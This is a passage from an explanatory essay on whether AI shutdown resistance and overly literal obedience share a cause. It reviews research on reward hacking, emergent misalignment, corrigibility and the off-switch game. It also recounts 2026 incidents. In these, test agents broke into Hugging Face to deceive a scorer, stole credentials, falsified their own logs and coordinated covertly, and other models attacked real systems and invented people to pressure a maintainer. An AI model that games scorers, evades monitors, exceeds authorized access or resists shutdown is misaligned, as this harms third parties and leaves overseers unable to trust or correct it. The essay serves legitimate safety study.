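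This reply is partly right, and it would explain why strict warnings backfire. But the developers still wanted a model that writes working programs, and inoculation doesn't give them one. On this account, the conflict that matters is between the reward and the instruction the model sees during training. A developer could remove that conflict and still have a model that cheats, which isn't what people usually mean by getting the objective right.

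Jose and Stastny also tried giving Llama advance permission to cheat by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described cheating favourably, defended that view in debates and approved of its own cheats. But after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than a model that wasn't trained on the documents. Misalignment scores for individual runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them.

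Their explanation is that Llama already associated reward hacking with bad behaviour, and that the documents may have strengthened this association instead of replacing it. When they instead used documents to associate reward hacking with particular ethical stances, models that later learned to cheat adopted those stances. How learning to cheat changes a model's other behaviour therefore depends partly on what the model already associates with cheating. A model's statements about its beliefs are also a poor predictor of what it will learn next.

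### Misalignment with no reward to game

Wider misalignment can appear without any flawed reward. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The models later praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They were only imitating examples during training, so they hadn't learned this behavior by fooling a scorer.

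Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned. Models trained on identical flawed code didn't either when users had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The flawed code alone therefore didn't cause the broad misalignment, which seems to have depended on whether the code implied bad intentions. Inoculation similarly changes what cheating implies.

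Uuk and colleagues are more sceptical. They classify the study as evidence of goal misgeneralization and rate it "weakly plausible", but suggest that the behaviour may be random or inconsistent. The comparison groups make pure randomness unlikely, although the effect varies a lot between models. When Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment on Olmo 32B, its average misalignment score rose by only about 4 percentage points. The classification is also questionable, because goal misgeneralization normally means learning the wrong goal from correct training, and this training was full of bad answers.

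Tan and colleagues produced some misalignment even from harmless data. They trained models to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. These models became more misaligned than models trained on popular tastes. Bad intentions alone don't easily explain this result, because the tastes harm nobody. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still perceives something malicious in the answers and moves away from its usual helpful character.

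If training works by changing a model's character, the model may resist control and praise dictators because both fit the character of a villain. Under instrumental convergence, a model instead resists because being stopped would prevent it from achieving its goal. Disabling a monitor that catches cheating could help a model whose only goal was high scores, but praising Nazis would have no obvious use. The variety of bad behaviour in these experiments fits the character explanation better.

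### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can hide misalignment instead of removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting model behaved well in ordinary tests without a system prompt, but gave misaligned answers when a new prompt called it a direct, honest assistant or a "maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning nor a copy fine-tuned on secure code did this.

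Mixing bad examples with good ones produced the same pattern. In one experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes containing poison, and the rest was ordinary recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip and never to someone bored on a road trip, so a test that never mentions fish would miss the problem.

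These results make the 75 to 90 percent fall in Anthropic's experiment harder to interpret, because researchers measured it without the inoculation prompt. Some of the misalignment might return in situations that resemble the training. However, Anthropic's model learned from its own attempts and wrote out its reasoning during training, and both differences probably help. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers it had written itself, the original inoculation prompt brought out misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers. In a separate experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning in the training answers reduced the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. They didn't test reinforcement learning itself.

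### A more direct route from reward to resistance

A flawed reward might also produce resistance without changing a model's character. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still earns more reward on average, training favours treating the rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what people want.

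Suppose a mission is worth 10 points, and the agent succeeds 50 percent of the time if it follows the rule and 90 percent of the time if it breaks it. Breaking the rule then gains 4 points on average. If the penalty for being caught is also 10 points, breaking the rule still raises the agent's expected score whenever the monitor catches fewer than 40 percent of violations. A monitor that catches half of them removes the incentive, but the incentive returns if the agent learns to evade the monitor and the detection rate drops to 30 percent. Baum argues that in this situation more training can make the agent less safe.

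This is a strong argument for the flawed reward as a common cause, because the same reward favours both cheating on the mission and defeating the monitor. But it is an analysis of incentives and doesn't establish how often training produces such an agent. It also applies only when breaking the rule helps with the mission, which is true of many access restrictions but not of an off switch that nobody is about to use.

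Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning teaches models to put the scorer ahead of other authorities. OpenAI observed o3's preference for its grader grow during a training run aimed at improving the model's abilities. In Thaman's comparison of two models built on the same base, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, had a cheating rate of 13.9 percent, while the model trained mainly on examples had a rate of 0.6 percent. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

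*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that present misalignment comes mainly from poor training incentives on tasks that are hard to check, and that inoculation prompting and training in good character haven't overcome this in practice. This is consistent with the inoculation experiments, because the essay is mostly about models that try to appear successful, and inoculation leaves the reward for doing so in place. The essay leaves open how much of the problem would remain if developers perfected the incentives in their current training environments.

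Penalizing every cheat that a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead confined the changes resulting from each detected cheat to a separate set of weights, which they deleted after training. In tests with small models and simple monitors, this prevented even cheats that the monitors couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task.

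## What does the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face show about the cause?

Most of the training experiments tested resistance to control with invented companies and simulated targets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on a security test. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher who spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents did and why.

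### The test and the break-in

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent receives software with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI wanted to measure how good its models are at hacking, so it ran them without the safeguards in its products. From July 7, it launched tens of thousands of agents. It intended each to work alone, without internet access.

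About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. They exploited flaws in both companies' systems, obtained credentials and copied four private code repositories. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed the incident two days later.

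The agents had escaped confinement, but the incident provides much less evidence about whether they would have resisted being stopped, which was not among the seven questions METR investigated. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because some outside process ended them. After Hugging Face revoked the credentials one of the remaining agents was using, that agent concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait. OpenAI's staff had an earlier chance to intervene on June 27, when they traced similar activity to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that there was no need to stop it.

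### Did the agents do what they were told?

Some press coverage treated the incident as a case of obedience. Kervin (2026) summarized it in the headline *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, and the article's description adds that nobody told the models not to do it. Schneier and Raghavan, who proposed the genie coefficient, also think the system took its goal literally.

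The instructions don't support this reading. According to METR, each agent was told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The instructions may not have mentioned outside companies, but getting the flag any other way broke the rule. The agents therefore disobeyed both the wording and the intention of the instructions, so they weren't being literally obedient.

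The agents did take the warning about failure seriously. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without using the specified flaw. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI hadn't set up any check on how flags were obtained. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check the record of each agent's work and disqualify a flag obtained the wrong way.

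This mistake explains much of what followed. The agents wanted to make their cheating look legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If they had known how lenient it was, many would probably have cheated without going on to attack Hugging Face.

It also complicates answer (b), that both failures come from a misspecified objective. The usual advice is to close the loopholes in a scorer. These agents believed OpenAI had already closed this loophole, so they looked for a way to deceive the scorer. The check they imagined made them more ambitious, although one that seemed impossible to fool might have discouraged them.

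The agents often recognized that they were out of bounds. METR used AI classifiers on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found many statements in which agents acknowledged this. It found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

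Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One refused to join the attack. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the other agents for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, although the plan was to send it from a computer that agents had already hacked. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. One noted that it could report some exposed credentials, then decided that this wasn't its task.

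Misunderstanding is therefore a poor explanation for the break-in. The agents were wrong about the scorer, but they knew what the people running the test wanted.

### What they wanted from Hugging Face

METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack, on the morning of July 11. An AI analyst labelled every motive it found, so one agent could have several.

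| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code, or direct access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

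The analyst also assigned each agent a main motive. For about 60 percent, it was understanding or accessing the scorer, and for roughly 30 percent, it was finding solutions or records.

OpenAI instead presents the break-in as an attempt to steal answers, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR's account explains more of the behaviour. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, and they knew how to calculate the flag, so they had little use for a stolen one. But the two accounts overlap. An agent might want the record of an earlier attempt either to copy a solution or to see how the scorer had treated it, and METR says it was often unclear which. OpenAI also describes attempts to trick the scorer, but doesn't give them as the reason for the attack.

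The two motives have different implications for loss of control. An agent that steals an answer is taking a shortcut, as o3 did when it copied identifiers from a grading folder, while one that studies a scorer to deceive it is also working against a form of oversight.

At least 20 percent of the agents in METR's dataset showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. All the falsified entries that METR found were small tests. In the cases it examined, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. But people use the same kind of record to find out what an agent has done, and METR's investigators had to rely on the transcripts that contained the falsified entries. Here, the same goal of passing the scorer led agents both to cheat and to weaken people's ability to oversee them.

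The 66 agents that sought shared computers or credentials also behaved much as instrumental convergence predicts, since such resources would help with many different tasks. But all the agents were trying to pass the same kind of test, so this doesn't show that almost any goal would lead to the same behavior.

METR's tally is preliminary. Three people couldn't read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These AI analysts made mistakes and often accepted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying without question. One didn't make clear that a misleadingly labelled change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. A second analyst, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first may have made it sound too serious. METR saw no analyst lying but couldn't rule it out,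 and it didn't have time to check the motive labels in detail. It also couldn't question the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

Even if every label were correct, the tally would depend on what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which may not reveal why they acted. Their statements that they were out of bounds seem more reliable than their justifications, because such statements would do little to excuse their actions.

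### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help others. Certain experiments on the scorer or the test environment could crash the agent that ran them, and often only the rest of the group could use the results. Long-running agents recruited others with little budget left. One agent got approval for an experiment on the condition that it accept "permadeath". Another still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run for the group. It agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

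That remark reflects the mistaken belief about the scorer. Agents that had seen the calculated flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find it in their records and fail them whatever they did next, so they thought they had little to lose. Others were more careful. The agent that first proposed one series of experiments cancelled its own experiment minutes before submitting its work, because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

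The agents may have learned a broader goal than passing their own tasks, such as getting tasks of this kind marked as passed, whichever agent was doing them. That would explain why an agent that expected to fail would use its remaining effort to help others. It would also explain why agents would end their own runs, which a drive to survive doesn't explain. By Bostrom's point about copies, an agent with this broader goal loses little by stopping if others will carry on.

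The agents may also have learned to do what fellow agents asked. One reasoned, "We should obey collective." METR notes that agents may have treated requests on the message board as instructions, and a quarter of those in the tally mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Some of these agents were therefore obeying one another instead of the people running the test, which makes it hard to treat obedience and escape as simple opposites, as answer (a) does.

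### Where the behaviour came from

METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on this comes mainly from OpenAI. Its report discusses four likely contributors.

The clearest numbers are for impossible tasks. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On average, each unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as each of the others. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be attacked through the specified flaw.

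Time may explain part of that difference, because an agent that solves its task can stop, while one with an impossible task keeps working and has longer to find the board. An impossible task also doesn't determine how an agent responds. The instructions asked for a flag and restricted how to get it. An agent that couldn't do both could have reported the problem, but these agents abandoned the restriction.

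Training had rewarded similar choices. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the website gave it no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. It had broken a security boundary to satisfy the instruction literally, so the reward could strengthen both its literal obedience and its tendency to break such boundaries.

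OpenAI found that cheating increased during the training runs that contributed to the incident. Attempts to probe out-of-bounds systems also increased in one run used to train the research model. A flawed reward would produce both increases. OpenAI also points out that developers sometimes want models to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to define which shortcuts count as cheating.

Persistence is another trait that developers want. The agents rarely gave up on a task, and they became more likely to join the message board as they used more reasoning. Persistence seems to have made other problems worse, because agents that ran out of permitted methods went on to try forbidden ones.

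The last contributor is cooperation. OpenAI trains its models to work together through a dedicated tool. In rare cases during training, agents also used improvised channels when the tool was off. In May, for example, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking others to upload it. OpenAI thinks the habit began as a generalization from training with the official tool. That resembles goal misgeneralization, because cooperation was right in the setting where models learned it. But training then rewarded some of the unauthorized cooperation, so a flawed reward strengthened a habit it probably didn't create. Over one training run, unauthorized messages stayed about equally common, but the proportion of serious cases rose sharply, including cases where agents passed on data they weren't supposed to share.

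These findings are correlational. To measure how much the flawed rewards contributed, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without them. Controlled experiments make a substantial contribution plausible. In one, reported in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a model trained on 80 cheatable environments attacked outside systems in simulations.

### The effect of a different prompt

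After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily models break into systems outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the system prompt and agent software that OpenAI uses in its products. That system prompt encourages models to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

Changing the prompt and the software doesn't change a model's weights, so the underlying tendencies presumably remained. This fits Nanda's view of how much written instructions can control, although METR's request to o3 not to cheat had no effect. A general rule about staying within bounds may work better than a rule about how to do one task. Or the software may have been responsible, since OpenAI changed it along with the prompt.

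The experiments measured break-ins, so they don't show whether the agents also cheated less. If cheating continued at the old rate, the prompt would have reduced break-ins without reducing cheating. OpenAI had also restricted access to the research model behind most of the attack, so the result may apply only to other models. A 100-fold reduction also isn't complete protection in a test this large, because it would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and the original attack began with a credential that a single agent had found and shared.

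### Models that were never told to stay off the internet

Kervin's summary better fits another incident from that July, described in the *Incident Report* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Models accessed GitHub without authorization during a hacking exercise, which AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It gave them no rules against misusing that access, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed any.

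Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert, and no agent had tried to break out of the test environment.

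Some prompts contained errors that led agents to believe they couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its intended scope. That resembles the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, but agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agents knew they were dealing with real people, as its evidence is mixed.

The models' beliefs about their targets are central to the incidents that Anthropic found when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations in a total of six runs. The prompts told the models to find a flag in a simulation and said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that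 the models had mostly mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, and called this "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment.

On that reading, the models had made an honest mistake. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation after further tests and the discovery of a fourth incident. It now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuing a task. It also says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own account of them.

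The three models it studied closely reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it concluded about its target | What happened when researchers reran parts of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when there were clues that it had no authorization |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation, despite strong evidence against this | Clearer signs of reality barely changed its actions; it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
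| Internal research model | Part of a simulation, then real, at which point it stopped | It usually continued the attack |

Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. At several points it noted that its next step would work whether or not the target was real. When researchers questioned it later, it more readily admitted possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

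According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, fresh copies of Mythos 5 reviewed the results of its actions one at a time and judged that 79 percent came from real systems. During the incident, the original model had recognized this for only 1 percent of its actions. The comparison is uneven because the fresh copies had to consider the question, while the original often ignored it. Still, it suggests that Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly when it wasn't trying to complete a task.

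Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in its reinforcement-learning runs but didn't become more common as training went on, unlike the cheating and probing at OpenAI. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

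In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. It had no evident drive to continue at all costs, so a working way to give up might have prevented the attack. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution and to write limits as instructions. A model that goes online after being told "You should not access the internet" is disobeying an instruction. In these tests, the limit was instead written as a statement of fact, "You do not have internet access", which was false.

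### Which answer fits each case?

Claude Opus 4.7 fits answer (b) best, at least with respect to its instructions. Nobody had told it which systems were in scope, and evidence that the attack was unauthorized made it much less likely to proceed. Mythos 5 fits answer (c), the competent pursuit of an unintended goal, because better information barely changed its behavior until that information was impossible to dismiss. The internal research model is harder to place because it stopped in the original run but usually continued in the reruns.

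The AISI incident falls between (b) and (c). A rule against targeting real people might have prevented it, but AISI hasn't reported testing one. The large difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both lacked such a rule, suggests that its absence wasn't the only cause.

Answer (a) is partly right about the Hugging Face break-in, because an agent that obeyed the rule about using only the specified flaw would never have joined the attack. But stricter obedience would have helped only because that rule existed. Neither AISI's agents nor Anthropic's had a rule that covered what they did.

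The Hugging Face case best fits answer (d), that the two problems share a condition but escape requires further ones. The shared condition seems to have been a learned drive to get tasks past a scorer, which flawed rewards had probably strengthened. But most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the attack, even though they ran on only a few models. METR counted 533 agents that were already active on the message board when the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them quickly took part. This suggests that attackers differed from the rest mainly in their circumstances, such as having an impossible task, a long time to work on it and contact with other agents.

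## Can one failure occur, or be cured, without the other?

The Hugging Face break-in suggests that escape needs conditions that literal obedience doesn't. If so, each failure should sometimes occur alone, and some remedies should reduce one without changing the other.

### Four kinds of case

| | People can still stop the system | People can't stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| It satisfies the words and defeats the intention | An assistant sent to buy milk from the corner store finds none there. It buys milk from another grocer, sells it to the corner store and buys it back. | Someone orders a system to keep a website running at all costs. It blocks the owner's own attempt to close the site. |
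| It doesn't do this | The assistant reports that the store has no milk, and comes home when asked. | A system understands its users' interests well. It refuses to shut down because it is convinced they still need it. |

The milk errand comes from Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). It ends in a silly transaction that leaves everyone in control.

The order about the website produces both failures because the owner was thinking of crashes and attacks and didn't consider that they would one day want to close the site. If the owner had meant the order to hold even against their own later requests, only the loss of control would remain. Odysseus gave this kind of order when he told his crew to keep him tied to the mast however much he begged. A system that ignored a later plea under such an order would be following both the words and the intention, but its owner still couldn't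 stop it.

A benevolent system that refuses to shut down is the hardest case for the single-cause claim. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that the classic argument for AI takeover applies about as strongly to an AI whose long-term values are exactly right. Such an AI would take power because power would help it do good. The future might go well, but people would no longer be in charge of it.

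Each failure has occurred without the other in tests of real models. When o3 copied answers from a grading folder, it followed its instructions literally and didn't resist anyone. Grok 4 blocked shutdowns that its instructions told it to allow, so overly literal obedience can't explain its resistance.

Escape is therefore not just literal obedience by a more powerful system. The two could still share a cause, just as the same virus can give one patient a fever and another a cough. Remedies are better evidence of whether they do, as long as the remedies act on a cause. Cough syrup only treats a symptom, so if it relieves a cough but not a fever, that is little evidence that the two have different causes.

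### Christiano's two routes to losing control

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways people could lose control of AI. In one, machine learning makes institutions much better at reaching goals they can measure. A police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by suppressing complaints, and Christiano expects systems that pursue the number to end up suppressing complaints. For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually this becomes too complicated for them, and they hand the work to systems that pursue measures of their own. Millions of systems with simple goals then work against large attempts to fix the problems. This can happen without any system disabling an off switch, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that control has been lost.

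The other route starts in training, which tries out huge numbers of policies and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence would score well, because good scores are a way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would find such policies. Many different goals lead to influence-seeking, which makes finding one more likely, but training changes policies gradually, so early attempts at influence-seeking might be too crude to score well. Christiano thinks it very plausible that such systems would appear by default. They would make themselves useful until a war, a cyberattack or some other crisis left people unable to recover from many automated systems failing at once.

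A better measure would help on the first route, as answer (b) predicts. It would help much less on the second, because an influence-seeking system games whatever standard people apply. But Christiano sees no clear distinction between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all. Suppose an automated police system starts seizing resources and resists attempts to decommission it. It might be protecting its complaint figures, or it might never have been pursuing them. Observers couldn't easily tell which, but they could learn something by correcting the measure and seeing whether the behaviour stopped.

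### Making a system unsure of its objective

In experiments, two remedies have reduced one failure without curing the other. Clearer instructions about shutdown stopped o3 from resisting it, but asking o3 not to cheat had no effect on its cheating. Inoculation prompting reduced wider misalignment in some models that continued to cheat. Russell's assistance game, in which a machine is uncertain about what people want, is a better candidate for reducing both failures.

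Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when this uncertainty makes a robot leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot doesn't know how much an action would be worth to a person. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, and being off has a value of zero.

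Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 on average. If the robot waits for an informed person, that person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 on average. The difference of 4 is the average harm the person would prevent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person always chooses correctly, and is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could turn out either way.

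Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, but the person wrongly stops it a tenth of the time. Acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. This is sometimes the right choice. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

A short calculation connects the two cases. Let p be the robot's probability that the action is good, and let e be the probability that the person decides wrongly, which is the same for good and bad actions. With these payoffs, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10(p − e). Waiting is better when e is less than 1 − p, meaning the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

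| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time | Does the robot leave the switch alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 6 | 7 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 8 | 8 | Either |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | No |
| 1.00 | 10 | 9 | No |

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the robot estimates a person's preferences from signals. The robot never disables its switch if the person is fully rational, but if the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

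### What happens when the robot has finished learning?

The table also shows the main weakness of this remedy: as a robot learns what people want, it becomes more confident and has less reason to defer to them. Researchers at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI needs people's guidance only until it has learned the colour. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown even before it finishes learning, since it expects to do better later by its own standard.

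A robot that has learned what people really want arguably doesn't need correcting, but it can't learn this if the truth lies outside the range of possibilities it considers. For example, if an AI that makes paperclips never considers that people might not want paperclips, nothing they do can teach it this. If they tried to switch it off, it would learn at most that they dislike the paperclips' colour. Nobody knows how to specify a range that is certain to include what people want, and the off switch was supposed to protect people from this kind of mistake.

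This example is good evidence for a version of the single-cause claim, because one mistake, in the range of objectives, produces both the unwanted paperclips and the refusal to stop. But if designers get the range right, one failure can occur without the other. As the robot learns, it produces literal results less often but also has less reason to accept correction, so it could become the benevolent system that won't shut down.

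Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern with orders in general in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They compared a robot that follows every order literally with one that uses past orders to infer what a person wants. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that infers well does better, but only because it sometimes disobeys. In simulations with ten possible actions, the inferring robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only orders to take the best available action.

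The gain depends on the robot having a good model of what people care about. Milli and colleagues found that a robot disobeys more than it should when its model leaves out something people care about, and is more obedient when its model includes irrelevant factors. They therefore recommend richer models and, for now, erring on the side of obedience.

An example in their proof shows how badly an incomplete model could go wrong. A robot can choose among three actions, which score −1, 0 and +1 on everything it thinks a person might value. Whatever weights the person puts on those things, including negative ones, the middle action is never the single best choice, so the robot never follows an order to take it. If the middle action is doing nothing, the robot will never obey an order to stop. It would treat the order as a human error because no preference in its model could explain it.

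Designers could let a robot use its judgment about ordinary orders but treat "stop" differently. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) builds this separation into an assistance game. Each action comes with a yes-or-no instruction about shutdown, and the robot's preferences about its task and about shutdown must not depend on each other.

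### Correcting the response to shutdown alone

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) tried to design a corrigible agent. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) lists their four requirements. The agent must tolerate or assist attempts to change it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It must also tend to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it develops.

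Their best-known method, utility indifference, gives the agent one set of values for its ordinary task and another that makes shutting down its aim once someone presses the shutdown button. Designers then adjust the values so that the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. If it expects 1 point for finishing its task and 0.2 for shutting down, they add 0.8 to the value of shutting down. The agent then gains nothing by disabling the button, so it will leave the button alone if disabling it takes even a little time or effort.

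An agent that doesn't care about the button also has no reason to repair it, which violates the third requirement. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2014), acknowledged that no proposal had yet met all the requirements and called the problem "wide-open".

Even complete indifference to shutdown would leave literal obedience as it was. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the aim as making an agent accept shutdown without otherwise affecting its behaviour. Such an agent running a bottle factory would still make bottles nobody wants, but its owner could turn it off. This would be only weak evidence that the two failures have separate causes, because indifference could suppress resistance whatever produced it. Success would still support answer (d), since it would show that a bad objective leads to resistance only in agents that care whether people stop them.

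### Removing the preference for a longer run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that an agent should have no preference about how long it runs. It can still prefer earning $2 to earning $1 over the same period.

Ordinary indifference can't remove an agent's reason to delay shutdown. If an agent is indifferent between a short run and a long run that earns $1, it will prefer a long run that earns $2 to the short run, and so has a reason to delay shutdown. Thornley wants the agent to have no preference between short and long runs, even when one of them earns an extra dollar. People seem to lack preferences in this way, since someone who can't choose between two very different careers often still can't choose after a small raise in one of them. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

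Thornley adds a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Suppose an agent can use its first turn either to earn 1 point or to block its shutdown button. If it is still running on the second turn, it earns 2 more points.

| | Leave the button alone | Block the button |
|---|---|---|
| Total if shutdown comes after one turn | 1 point (90% likely) | 0 points (10% likely) |
| Total if shutdown comes after two turns | 3 points (10% likely) | 2 points (90% likely) |
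| Average | 1.2 points | 1.8 points |

An agent that maximizes its average score blocks the button. Thornley's agent instead compares the options one row at a time, and it leaves the button alone because doing so earns more in each row.

Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept the money, so you should never pay. The argument leaves out the fact that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley's agent similarly ignores that blocking the button makes a longer run more likely. This is deliberate, since it removes the incentive to resist, but it can be a drawback when people want the agent to continue. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent in a simple grid game can press a button that extends the game from two steps to five, giving it time to collect more coins. A perfectly neutral agent presses the button only half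 the time, however many coins it would gain.

Thorstad also questions whether designers need to accept this tradeoff. A dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it may still drop it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes could likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. A request to stop is also evidence that something may be about to go badly wrong. This hope is reasonable, but it assumes that training has already made the agent care about people's wishes, which is what researchers are trying to establish.

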